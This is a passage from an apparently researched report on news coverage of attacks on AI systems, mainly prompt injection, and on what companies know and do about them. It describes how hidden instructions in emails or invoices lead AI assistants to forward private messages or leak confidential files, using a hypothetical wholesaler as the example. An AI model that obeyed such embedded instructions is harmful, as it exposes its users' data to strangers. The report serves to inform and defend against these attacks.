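| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | No separate theme | Part of three themes out of five | No separate theme | No separate theme |
| Allaham and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Part of a category with 36% | 33% misuse of AI, 15% privacy leaks and attacks on AI combined |
| AI Incident Database | 26% system failures | Not measured | Hardly any incidents | 29% misuse of AI, 8% privacy leaks and attacks on AI combined |
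| OECD | Not measured | Not measured | No separate share | Attacks with AI and on AI in one count |

The 10% in the top row refers to AI that contributes to crime or conflict, not to AI that somebody attacks. An article about a car that misread a stop sign with tape on it would probably have counted as a report of AI's shortcomings.

The news may cover a topic even if a study has no category for it, since researchers choose categories to suit the debates they want to study. The gap would be fairly easy to fill because Allaham and colleagues already have thousands of articles and a scheme with the right subcategory. Someone would need to code whether the AI in each story was the weapon, was the target or simply malfunctioned, and allow more than one answer.

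### Examples from large outlets

The subject does reach general readers. On 23 December 2025, two days after Lenny's Podcast released the interview with Schulhoff, the business magazine Fortune published a full article on prompt injection, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025). Nolan explained the attack, OpenAI's automated attacker and the precautions users can take. She also quoted outside critics, including Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, who doubted that searching for attacks could fix the underlying problem and said it was reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

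Before the article appeared, security researchers had spoken to Fortune about the risks of giving agents passwords and permissions. VentureBeat and PYMNTS have also covered attacks on agents, as have specialist publications such as CyberScoop and SC Media. The press therefore does cover the subject, but these examples aren't evidence of how common the coverage is, because anyone who searches for articles on prompt injection will find some.

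Fortune's list of its latest AI stories that day had six entries. One was the article on prompt injection. The others covered a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive about future graduates' jobs in space, young billionaires, Google's chips and energy, the contribution of AI spending to economic growth, and the public backlash against AI. The list shows that an outlet can explain prompt injection well and still devote most of its AI coverage to other things, though a single list proves nothing about the press as a whole.

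News stories sometimes report an attack on an AI system as an attack carried out with one. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, published in TIME in January 2026, Booth (2026) wrote that reports of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022, though an editor at the AI Incident Database attributed part of the general rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny. One of Booth's examples was a cyberattack in which a group used Anthropic's Claude Code. By Schulhoff's account, the group first tricked Claude Code, but the TIME article mentions only the cyberattack. Someone coding the article would reasonably record a case of misuse, and the statistics would omit the successful attack on the model.

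### Which parts of the claim survive

AI news in the three American newspapers was not mostly hype in 2021–22. Nobody has shown that the large outlets' coverage has been mostly hype since then, although the African study describes hype in online news elsewhere. A milder version of the claim that AI news is hype has better support, since most of the articles Allaham and colleagues collected reported no harm from AI, and business makes up a large share of the themes in recent headlines.

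There is little evidence on how the news covers job losses. The American newspapers hardly mentioned mass job losses before ChatGPT. The subject may well have become a major one since, given the size of the socioeconomic category, but none of these studies has measured it separately.

Attacks on AI very probably receive less coverage than crimes committed with AI. The privacy and security category had less than half as many articles as misuse in the six-country study, and about a quarter as many incidents in the AI Incident Database. Both of its counts include leaks that involved no attacker. Misclassified stories like the one about Claude Code would narrow the gap, but it would take a great many of them to close it.

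Whether attacks on AI systems are neglected depends on how much coverage they deserve. Given the harm so far, a small share may be about right, because deepfake scams have many known victims while confirmed losses from attacks on AI are few. But the share looks too small given the harm that could follow as companies give agents access to email and payments. None of the studies compares coverage with either past or potential harm, and the comparison with past harm would be difficult anyway, since journalists can't report thefts that the victims never noticed.

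## Why some AI stories become news and attacks on AI systems often do not

Attacks on AI systems very probably get less coverage than crimes committed with AI, but this may not be because editors consider them less important. A journalist has to hear about an event before anyone can judge it, and then has to be able to check it and interest readers in it. Researchers have measured parts of this process, mainly who supplies the information. Most explanations of why attacks in particular go unreported are still conjecture.

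### From event to story

The table shows how three kinds of AI story typically reach the news.

| | Product launch | Layoffs attributed to AI | Newly found weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information? | The company | The employer, its staff or a union | The researcher who found it, or the developer |
| Who can confirm it? | Anyone who tries the product, though many claims are hard to test | Staff can confirm the cuts, but hardly anyone can confirm the cause | Mainly the developer, which has the records |
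| Who is visibly affected? | Customers | People who lose their jobs | Often nobody yet |
| Who wants it published? | The company | Staff and unions, and sometimes the employer | The researcher, and companies that sell protection |

A product launch is easy to report because the company chooses the day, writes the announcement and offers an executive to quote. A reporter can try the product within minutes, though checking the company's claims takes much longer.

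The size of a layoff is fairly easy to confirm, because staff talk and American law requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs. The cause is much harder to establish. An employer whose sales have fallen may prefer to credit AI because that makes the cuts look like progress, and outsiders can't easily disprove it. But the layoff is news even if the explanation is wrong, because people have lost their jobs.

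Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden sentence in an email makes a popular assistant forward private messages. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the developer privately and agrees not to publish for a set period, often about 90 days, while the developer works on a fix. The researcher then publishes an account, perhaps to coincide with a conference. A reporter who tries to repeat the attack may fail, either because the developer has fixed the problem or because the model happened to ignore the text this time. The developer can confirm what happened but also truthfully say that it has dealt with the flaw and knows of no victims, which leaves the reporter with a story about something that could have happened.

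Researchers still have reasons to publish. The people who attacked the online bank Bunq's assistant with a €0.02 transfer gave their write-up a title about helping the bank secure it, which is good advertising for a security business.

### Announcements and sources

The influence of company announcements is the best measured of the proposed causes. In 2018, Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, which ranged from smartphones and running shoes to brain preservation, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as governments. (The institute's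 press release describes the 33% as a share of articles, but the researchers later described it as a share of unique sources.)

These figures come from one country and predate ChatGPT. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites similar findings from Canada and a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic subject. Most of that research also predates the boom in generative AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that more recent coverage in North America leans towards caution, so reporters can evidently start from a company's announcement and still be critical of it.

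For *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues asked British technology journalists how they worked. One estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Some admitted reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so a person quoted in one story is likely to be quoted in several more.

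A company's announcement can also get an attack into the news. Fortune and CyberScoop both wrote about prompt injection in December 2025, after OpenAI published a post on its Atlas browser. Two articles are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that reporters find an attack easier to cover when a large company describes it. The company then also chooses which attack the public hears about.

#### Whom journalists quote

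Barakat's *Selective Perspectives* examined the people the New York Times quoted in its reporting on AI between January and March 2024. Of these, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry and 6% for civil society organisations. The newspaper covered Elon Musk and Sam Altman more than any other individuals. Barakat (2024) adds in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* that articles called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

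The 67% measures who gets quoted, not who decides what a story says. Even a reporter investigating OpenAI would quote people who work there. Articles about cars presumably quote many carmakers' employees, and without a comparison to other industries it is hard to say how unusual the AI coverage is.

Even academic sources often have ties to industry. Brennen and colleagues counted news mentions of the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the same number in the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but 18.3% of academic citations. However, twelve people accounted for 64.1% of all mentions, and nine of them had strong industry ties, so a few celebrities had a large effect on the result. Companies also hire scholars who are already famous, so the fame may have come before the affiliation.

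Journalists may have used more industry sources as they began to describe automation as "AI". According to a published summary of Dodds and colleagues' *AI Hype in Journalism*, journalists covering automation used to rely on government officials and administrators, but shifted to technology executives once AI became the main way to describe the subject.

Journalists' heavy reliance on industry sources is therefore well documented, at least for particular outlets and years. Vicsek and colleagues also found that articles were more often positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The idea that this reliance keeps attacks out of the news is still conjecture. Much of the public information about attacks also comes from industry, including Google's search for injections on the web and Anthropic's test reports. A journalist who talks only to companies will hear about attacks,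 but mostly from those with a product to defend or protection to sell.

Which part of the newsroom covers AI may also matter. At least 39% of the American articles reporting harm from AI that Allaham and colleagues could retrieve came from business outlets such as Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC. Their readers want to know about companies, markets and work, and a weakness in an email assistant becomes a business story mainly if it costs somebody money.

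### Novelty and large claims

A common complaint is that news organisations reward whatever is new. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, who holds a journalism chair at the University of North Carolina, says journalists rarely go back to ask whether a product worked or what its drawbacks were, because they have moved on to the next one. If Porto is right, this would particularly affect coverage of weaknesses, since many are found only after a product has been on sale for some time.

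Prompt injection is also hard to present as news because it was named in 2022 and each demonstration can look much like the previous one with a different product.

Porto's account is informed opinion, but the 2019 interviews give it some first-hand support. Journalists at tabloids and online-only outlets said they had to meet regular traffic targets, and the researchers found that tight deadlines pushed them towards reliable topics. But the researchers didn't compare how many readers stories about launches and attacks attract, so it is only a guess that attacks would attract fewer.

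The media can keep reporting a large claim months after it was first made. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, told the Financial Times that AI would take over white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months, including those of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. A commentary from UTS (2026), an Australian university, pointed out that business and technology media were reporting the forecast again in May. The commentary does not suggest that any new evidence had appeared since February.

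Suleyman's position probably helped him get coverage. A researcher in Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* says, "Not everyone has the same capacity to create hype." Schulhoff's prediction of real-world harm was also striking, but he made it on a podcast and doesn't run a large company. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, defended reporters to Straight Arrow, arguing that journalists have to ask about it when prominent people in AI say publicly that their products will put most people out of work. On this view, part of the coverage of jobs is coverage of company statements.

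News organisations may also benefit from excitement about AI. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) proposes that they can gain standing by either adopting hype or resisting it, and that hype influences how they spend scarce resources. According to the summary of *AI Hype in Journalism*, Associated Press staff relabelled existing automation projects as "AI" to secure funding and legitimacy. It is reasonable to suspect that a news organisation that promotes its own AI tools might be slower to report attacks on such tools, but the first work is theoretical and the Associated Press example doesn't test this.

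### What the public worries about

Editors might cover jobs more than attacks because their readers worry more about work. American surveys find a lot of worry about jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey on the subject, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both the job market and people's own jobs. Konduparty (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll about households. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports another Pew survey, which included a question about the security of personal information.

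| Survey | Date | Answer | Share | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | June 2026 | AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 71% | 64% in 2024 |
| Quinnipiac University | March 2026 | AI will reduce job opportunities | 70% | 56% in April 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University, employed people only | March 2026 | Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 30% | 21% in April 2025 |
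| Konduparty | June 2026 | Worried that AI could put someone in the household out of work | 53% | – |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | AI will make their personal information less secure | 71% | – |

Worry about jobs is rising quickly, although far more people expect AI to damage the job market than fear for their own job. General unease about AI has risen more slowly. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents in the same Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023.

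The two Pew surveys produced the same figure, 71%, for fewer jobs and for less secure personal information. But in the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, social and economic harms appeared more than twice as often as privacy and security. This suggests that public worry alone doesn't decide what journalists cover, though the comparison is rough because social and economic harms include much more than job losses.

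Better evidence against the idea comes from before ChatGPT. McClain and Park note that job loss was already among the main reasons for Americans' concern about AI in 2021, yet the newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied hardly mentioned mass job losses in 2022. So the worry didn't depend on heavy coverage in those newspapers, though it could have come from television, social media or films.

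None of the questions in the table was about attacks on AI systems. Someone who expects AI to make personal information less secure may be thinking of companies that collect data, criminals who use AI, or a chatbot that reveals private conversations. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, has a similar limitation. It found that 65% of people believed AI could give accurate and reliable results, but only 52% believed in its safety, security and ethics, a measure that also covers fairness, privacy and effects on people.

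The surveys therefore measure widespread worry about jobs and data, but not about hijacked assistants. Editors may respond to either worry, but this is conjecture. News coverage may also help cause the worry, and surveys like these can't separate the two effects.

### Why weaknesses are hard to report

Technical difficulty may keep attacks on AI systems out of the news, though these studies haven't measured its effect directly. Barakat found that the New York Times articles used the word "chatbot" 180 times, but "large language models" and "natural language processing" fewer than 20 times. British media companies had also cut specialist science and technology reporting, according to J. Scott Brennen, lead author of the 2018 study. A general reporter with little time may well choose a story that needs less explaining.

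However, the basic idea of prompt injection isn't especially hard to explain, and Fortune explained it to a general business audience. The measurements are much harder to turn into a headline because results for a single model vary so much from test to test. Technical difficulty may also lead to a distorted story more often than to no story, as in TIME's incomplete account of the Claude Code attack.

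Confidential disclosure more clearly affects timing, because it delays publication and gives the developer time to prepare an answer. Researchers have a good reason to wait, since publishing a working attack before the fix would give it to criminals. But the practice developed for conventional software, where an engineer can usually correct the faulty code and the researcher can then publish safely. A reworded injection may still work after a developer updates a language model. The developer can therefore keep arguing that publication is dangerous, and a responsible researcher may leave out the wording that would have made the story concrete.

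Many weaknesses never reach outside researchers because developers find them with their own red-teamers and automated attackers, then decide what to publish. Nobody outside the companies can count the private reports, so nobody has measured how much confidentiality affects the amount of coverage.

Attacks on AI systems may often fail to become news because they lack identifiable victims. This explanation best fits the known cases, though it is also conjecture. The theft from the wallet linked to Grok involved a famous chatbot, a sum of money and a public record of the transfer, and several outlets reported it. Deepfake scams, which are prominent in the AI Incident Database, often have a victim who can describe what happened. An indirect injection that copies a company's email leaves reporters with nobody to interview, particularly if the company hasn't noticed it.

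But journalists also write about harm that hasn't happened yet. Suleyman's forecast had no victims in February and apparently still had none in May. Perhaps it's enough that readers can imagine themselves as the victim. Most adults can imagine losing a job, but 51% of Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that they didn't use chatbots, and presumably fewer people have given an AI agent access to their email than use chatbots.

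### The case for the present balance

The simplest explanation is that editors are right to give AI's effect on work more coverage. Changes to work could affect nearly every household, while confirmed losses from attacks on AI systems are few and mostly small, so equal coverage would be hard to justify. The surveys don't settle this, because they measure fear of losing a job, not the number of jobs lost. Still, a reader choosing a career can use reporting on AI and work immediately, while someone whose chatbot has no access to private data or tools needs to do little about prompt injection beyond being careful when it gets that access.

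Readers can also learn about these attacks from technology magazines. Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues, in *AI and cybersecurity*, searched WIRED for articles from March 2023 to April 2024 that contained both "artificial intelligence" and "cybersecurity". They found 138, or about ten a month. The 30 they studied closely included a 2023 article titled *Generative AI's Biggest Security Flaw Is Not Easy to Fix*. Others in the sample concern ransomware, a deepfake of a school principal and government policy, so the 138 can't all be about attacks on AI. The researchers also criticised WIRED for favouring the view that technology can solve these problems, and for giving little room to ordinary people and non-Western voices.

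Specialist security sites have also reported many of the individual attacks, though none of these studies has counted how many. Security staff read these sites and can act on the reports. The reports are less likely to reach the managers who decide to give an agent access to the company's email, because those managers are more likely to read the business press.

Security vendors are another reason for caution, because they also send out press releases and profit if customers are frightened. Malwarebytes' *90% of people don’t trust AI with their data* takes its headline from a survey of 1,200 readers of the company's own newsletter. The article says its sample is "probably skewed" towards people who care about privacy, but still calls the result a good indication of how much everyone should care. In Pew's nationally representative survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their information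 less secure. Only Pew's figure describes the public, but the questions differ, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure exaggeration.

Vendors such as Check Point and Zscaler have made similar leaps in describing their own findings about attacks. An editor who has seen a few such claims has good reason to distrust the next one. But an editor who rejected Zscaler's report for its exaggerations would have missed the fake software site, one of the few documented attempts to steal money from agents on the open web.

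## What companies know about attacks on their AI systems, and what they leave unprotected

A manager who gives an AI agent access to the company's email may never have heard of prompt injection. Schulhoff thinks ignorance is the main reason companies are exposed, but a company can also be exposed when its staff know about the danger. There are four gaps, and each needs a different remedy:

- Nobody at the company knows that such attacks exist. Better information would help, including news coverage.
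- Security staff know about the attacks but not which AI systems their colleagues use. They need an inventory.
- The company believes its supplier has dealt with the problem. It needs to ask the supplier what the product can withstand, and to settle who pays if it fails.
- Staff know about the weakness but lack the skill, money or authority to fix it. Telling them about it again would change little.

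### Early studies of people who build AI

Microsoft researchers did some of the earliest work on this. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on it, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, apparently because it adds the three that gave no clear answer.)

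One security analyst said that attacks on AI systems looked "futuristic" and worried more about phishing. Even in 2020, some companies relied on their suppliers for protection. Some respondents assumed that free toolkits from companies like Google and Facebook were already secure against manipulation. Ten of the organisations rented machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust. The sample had no start-ups and was mostly organisations in security-sensitive fields, so a typical company may well have known less.

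For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data in 2023, to find out whether the attacks that researchers study could happen to real systems. They compared the access these people gave outsiders with the access that published attacks required. All six kinds of attack they considered were possible against some systems, but researchers often assumed an unrealistically strong attacker. In 13 of 16 papers on data poisoning, for example, the attacker could change 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took that much of their data from public sources. Many attacks on image classifiers needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries and 15.6% allowed unlimited queries.

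This criticism applies less to email assistants, because they routinely read text from strangers and an attacker needs only an email address. Grosse and colleagues also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, though many companies now use AI this way.

Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access to their systems. This suggests that knowledge alone may not change how companies set up their AI. But the researchers set a very strict threshold (*p* below 0.0009) because they ran 56 statistical tests, so they could have missed a modest effect.

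Schulhoff thinks people with a conventional security background tend to overlook attacks on AI. But *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a security background were more likely to worry about these attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The survey had only 12 participants, and neither the result for security education (*p* = 0.017) nor the one for security experience (*p* = 0.035) would remain significant after the usual correction for running six tests.

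### What official surveys found

The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Interviewers phoned 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, and asked the 239 current users whether they had security practices "explicitly regarding the AI technology" they deployed. Of those users, 40% said yes, 47% said no and 13% didn't know.

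Among businesses that said they had or planned such practices, 29% couldn't say what the practices were. Another 27% named "firewalls for AI", the most common answer. An ordinary firewall controls network connections and would let through an email with hidden instructions, though some respondents may have meant guardrails.

Businesses without such practices gave various reasons:

- 14% had not considered the matter or didn't know enough about it.
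- 14% said they didn't use AI for anything sensitive.
- 11% said AI wasn't widely used enough to need special measures.
- 10% said their general security practices covered it.

Only the first answer admits ignorance, and just 14% of businesses gave it. The true share of uninformed businesses is probably higher, because a manager who has never heard of prompt injection may sincerely say that the company's general practices are enough. Some of the other answers may be sensible, since a business that uses a chatbot only to draft advertisements, for example, has little for an attacker to steal.

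DSIT also asked what security features businesses expected AI companies to build into their products. Of the businesses asked, 39% expected none in particular and 33% were unsure. Only 3% said security was already built in, but many behaved as if the supplier took care of it. Just 31% of those that had bought off-the-shelf AI had their own security practices for it, compared with 63% of those that had paid someone to develop it for them, though that second group had only 35 businesses.

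The survey also suggests that some companies may not know which AI products they use. Interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for cyber security, yet 9% of the businesses using AI couldn't name the product.

DSIT warns that these businesses don't represent British business as a whole, since it deliberately included many larger ones. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered a more representative sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. In that group, 24% had practices to manage AI's security risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

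The fall from 40% to 24% doesn't show that protection got worse, because the later group includes businesses that were only considering AI and has a smaller proportion of large firms. Both questions were also so broad that a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot would count as a practice, though it does nothing to stop prompt injection.

In the later survey, only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, although 48% of large businesses had.

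Interviews for the same survey include the case of a manager at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business who knew about a weakness but lacked the authority to act. The manager pointed out that some new customer-management software didn't support multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, but the business adopted the software anyway.

### What industry surveys add

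Industry surveys include more questions about AI, but most of their respondents are security specialists, and companies that sell protection often pay for the surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, and the SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, have each published one. Two vendors have also produced surveys: Pentera published the *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), and Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t* reports on SandboxAQ's survey.

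| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 300 IT and security professionals | Google, which also helped to write the questions | Top concern was data exposure for 52%, model integrity for 12% and data poisoning for 10% |
| SANS Institute | 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders | 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft | 76% help to govern their company's AI, but more than half have no formal audit framework |
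| Pentera | 300 American security leaders | Pentera, which sells security testing | 50% lack expertise, 48% have limited visibility into AI use and 36% lack suitable tools |
| SandboxAQ | 102 senior security leaders in the US and EU | SandboxAQ, which has a cybersecurity business | 28% have done a full AI security assessment |

People who chose "data exposure" in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey may have had prompt injection in mind, since it is one cause of data exposure. For example, someone who fears that a hidden instruction could make an email assistant leak customer records might reasonably give that answer. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) takes the survey result as a sign that companies have the wrong priorities, and Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025) similarly contrasts the 52% with the much smaller number who worry most about threats such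 as prompt injection. But the answers don't show that people who chose "data exposure" have overlooked prompt injection.

The same survey contains better evidence that companies lack the ability to act. According to Tenable, 70% of executives said they were aware of AI's security implications, but 73% were neutral or lacked confidence in their organisation's ability to carry out a security strategy. Because the 73% includes neutral answers, it doesn't show how many executives lacked confidence.

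The SANS Institute's survey is mainly about how security teams use AI and how criminals attack with it. It found that 61% of practitioners used AI in red-teaming, which doesn't mean that they red-teamed their AI systems. Similarly, the 78% of organisations that reported confirmed or suspected "AI-enabled attacks" were describing attacks that used AI, not attacks on AI systems. The result on audits is more relevant, because it suggests that many security teams are responsible for AI without a formal way to check it.

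Pentera's summary of its survey, *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), reports that nearly 70% of security chiefs had limited insight into how their companies used AI. The Hacker News (2026), which calls the survey the *AI and Adversarial Testing Benchmark Report 2026*, plausibly connects this to responsibility for AI being spread across many teams. Another Pentera summary calls companies' problems "Foundational, Not Budget-Driven". The phrase means that they lack foundations rather than money, so it doesn't show that they are sufficiently aware of attacks.

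These figures are weak evidence. Pentera says that every company in its survey used AI, while the British government found that 45% of large businesses had adopted AI tools. The countries and dates differ, but a sample in which every company uses AI is probably not typical. Pentera also sells adversarial testing, which it concludes companies need.

SandboxAQ's best-known figure, 6%, is even harder to interpret because it has been described in three ways. Help Net Security first reports it as the share of organisations with a comprehensive security strategy for AI, then as the share with AI-specific protections across both IT and AI systems. A SandboxAQ manager describes it as the share with any AI security controls at all. A company could easily have some controls without having a comprehensive strategy.

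The industry surveys are most useful as evidence that security specialists feel short of skills and can't see all the AI in use. We can't use them to estimate how many companies have never heard of these attacks, because a company with a security chief is more likely than most to know about them.

### How one company becomes exposed

Imagine a wholesaler with 120 employees that buys an AI assistant for its finance director's email. The company is invented, but it makes assumptions that the surveys and tests suggest are easy to make:

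1. The managing director sees an impressive demonstration and wants the assistant installed within a month. The IT manager checks its encryption and login system, assuming that the usual checks are enough. They don't cover software that may follow instructions in the text it reads.
2. The supplier says the underlying model resists 97% of prompt injections. The IT manager assumes that an attacker therefore has a 3% chance of success. But the figure counts single attempts. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance, someone who sent 50 emails would succeed at least once with a probability of 78%. (The real figure might be lower, because some situations resist every attempt.)
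3. The company adds a guardrail that stopped 99% of attacks in its maker's tests. The IT manager assumes it will do as well against new attacks. It passed only static tests, and an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it gets through.
4. The installer connects the assistant to the inbox, the shared files and outgoing mail, because the demonstration used all three. The company assumes that the assistant will use this access only for what the finance director wants.
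5. The finance director has to approve each outgoing email. The company assumes that approval means careful reading, but after several hundred harmless emails the finance director clicks without looking.
6. The sales team connects an AI note-taker to the company's calendar without telling anyone. The IT manager's list still shows one AI system, and the company assumes the list is complete.
7. A stranger sends an invoice with hidden instructions. The assistant attaches a confidential price list to its reply, and the finance director approves it. No alarm goes off, so the company assumes that nothing has happened.
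8. Months later, a customer finds out that a competitor has its prices. The wholesaler assumes that the supplier will pay, but the supplier points out that the wholesaler chose the assistant's permissions.

Only some of these mistakes come from ignorance of prompt injection. The IT manager had heard of it and bought a guardrail for that reason. The wholesaler could have prevented this leak by denying the assistant access to shared files whenever it handled email from strangers.

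It could also have found the leak sooner. According to Tenable's summary, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to log a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. A series of failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

Some real companies are more cautious. A small utilities or production business told interviewers for the DSIT and Home Office survey that it was in no hurry to adopt AI. Its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website.

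### What AI developers tell buyers

The wholesaler would have had trouble checking the supplier's 97% because the leading developers publish very different kinds of figures. The table compares some of their recent results on hijacked agents.

| Developer | Published result | Attempts allowed | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate success rates for coding, browsing and computer use, with and without safeguards | From 1 to 200 | Existing attacks and automated attackers that adapt |
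| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections | 1 | OpenAI's own tests |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of scenarios when attacked by another copy of itself | Up to 150 | AI agents that adapt |

A buyer can't convert one of these results into another. OpenAI's figure is a share of attempts, Google's is a share of scenarios, and Anthropic gives both. Anthropic's figures are the most useful because a company can look up the kind of work it plans and see what a persistent attacker might achieve.

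Anthropic's openness can also make its models look bad. Claude Opus 5's worst coding result came against an attacker trained on the test's own scenarios, so comparing it with OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol would be misleading. OpenAI has published less flattering results too, from the attacks it held back from GPT-5.6's training. If buyers compare only headline figures, developers have a reason to publish results from easy tests and leave out those from hard ones.

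Even specialists can confuse the tests. The reference list of *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes Claude Opus 4.5's results on Gray Swan's older benchmark to the separate coding tests with Shade. With reasoning on, single attack attempts succeeded far less often in those coding tests than on the benchmark.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) proposes a fuller standard, under which developers would publish success rates for each type of attack whenever they release a model. Companies would hold back an update if it did worse against the most successful techniques, and would have someone review any model whose results differed by more than 15 percentage points between two sets of test conditions. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in more testing, but separate rates for each type would expose weaknesses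 that a good average hides.

The wholesaler needs test results for the assistant it is buying, including how many attempts the attackers had and whether they adapted to the assistant's defences. Better figures from developers wouldn't replace these results, because the assistant's supplier may use an older model, different filters or more powerful tools than the developer tested.

### Does news coverage make companies act?

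No survey described here measured whether news about attacks on AI changes how companies protect their AI systems. The closest evidence, which is about cyberattacks in general, suggests that news affects what managers talk about more than what their companies do.

In 44 interviews for the DSIT and Home Office survey, people from organisations of every type and size brought up recent large attacks without prompting. Some said the news had made their boards more interested in security. One chief executive "started asking a lot of questions" after a publicised case. In the survey itself, the share of businesses with a board member responsible for cyber security rose from 27% to 31%. But the share that had trained staff or raised their awareness in the past year stayed at 19%, and the share whose senior managers gave security a high priority did not change significantly. Some interviewees doubted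 that the news did more than raise general awareness.

This is a weak test, because part of the year covered by the training question came before some of the news. Even so, if heavy coverage of familiar attacks changes so little, more stories about prompt injection probably wouldn't be enough to protect many companies. The stories might have more effect on managers who have never heard of prompt injection.

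Famous incidents may also influence which attacks companies fear, though the evidence, from 2020, is slight. When Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose data poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples. The researchers suggested the reason might be Tay, a Microsoft chatbot notorious for the abusive posts it made after users manipulated it. One financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its worry. But fear of poisoning didn't necessarily lead to protection, since most of these organisations said they lacked the tools.

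Companies may learn more from their suppliers and professional bodies than from the news. In the DSIT and Home Office survey, 27% of businesses named outside consultants or IT providers as a source of security advice, while 4% named any government source and 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre. Official warnings can still reach businesses indirectly. For example, *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026), published by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, pointed readers to guidance on AI agents issued jointly by several national bodies.

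Of the businesses that had heard of at least one government security scheme, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing.

### Cost, competition and liability

Some companies may do little to protect their AI systems because past attacks have cost them little. In the DSIT and Home Office survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, but the median cost of a business's most disruptive one was £0, and only the most expensive 5% cost £4,000 or more. These figures are the businesses' own estimates and cover only attacks they noticed. They are also a poor guide to AI agents, which could do more damage as they gain permissions. But a manager who goes by experience will see little reason to spend much on defending against a new kind of attack.

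Some companies are also short of money. A small health and social care business said economic pressure meant it couldn't simply spend £18,000 on new computers. This doesn't contradict Pentera's survey, whose respondents were security leaders and presumably worked mostly for larger companies.

Competition could push companies to adopt AI before they can protect it. A transport or storage business told the British interviewers that excessive security measures could make it less competitive, though it was talking about security in general. The SandboxAQ manager, whose company sells security products, told Help Net Security that some large organisations were weakening their data security policies so that AI could use more of their information.

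Other evidence suggests that companies eager to use AI don't simply ignore security. In the DSIT survey, 42% of businesses with AI-specific security practices used AI to save money, compared with 29% of those without. The Cloud Security Alliance found that organisations with comprehensive AI policies were nearly twice as likely to adopt AI agents as those with partial or unfinished ones. Neither result shows that competition is harmless, because larger or better-run companies may be more likely both to use AI and to have such practices and policies.

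Unclear liability could weaken the incentive to protect AI even when everyone understands the danger. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* a year and would prevent a loss of *L* that otherwise has a yearly probability *p*. A company that expects to bear a share *s* of the loss will save money by paying for the safeguard only if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

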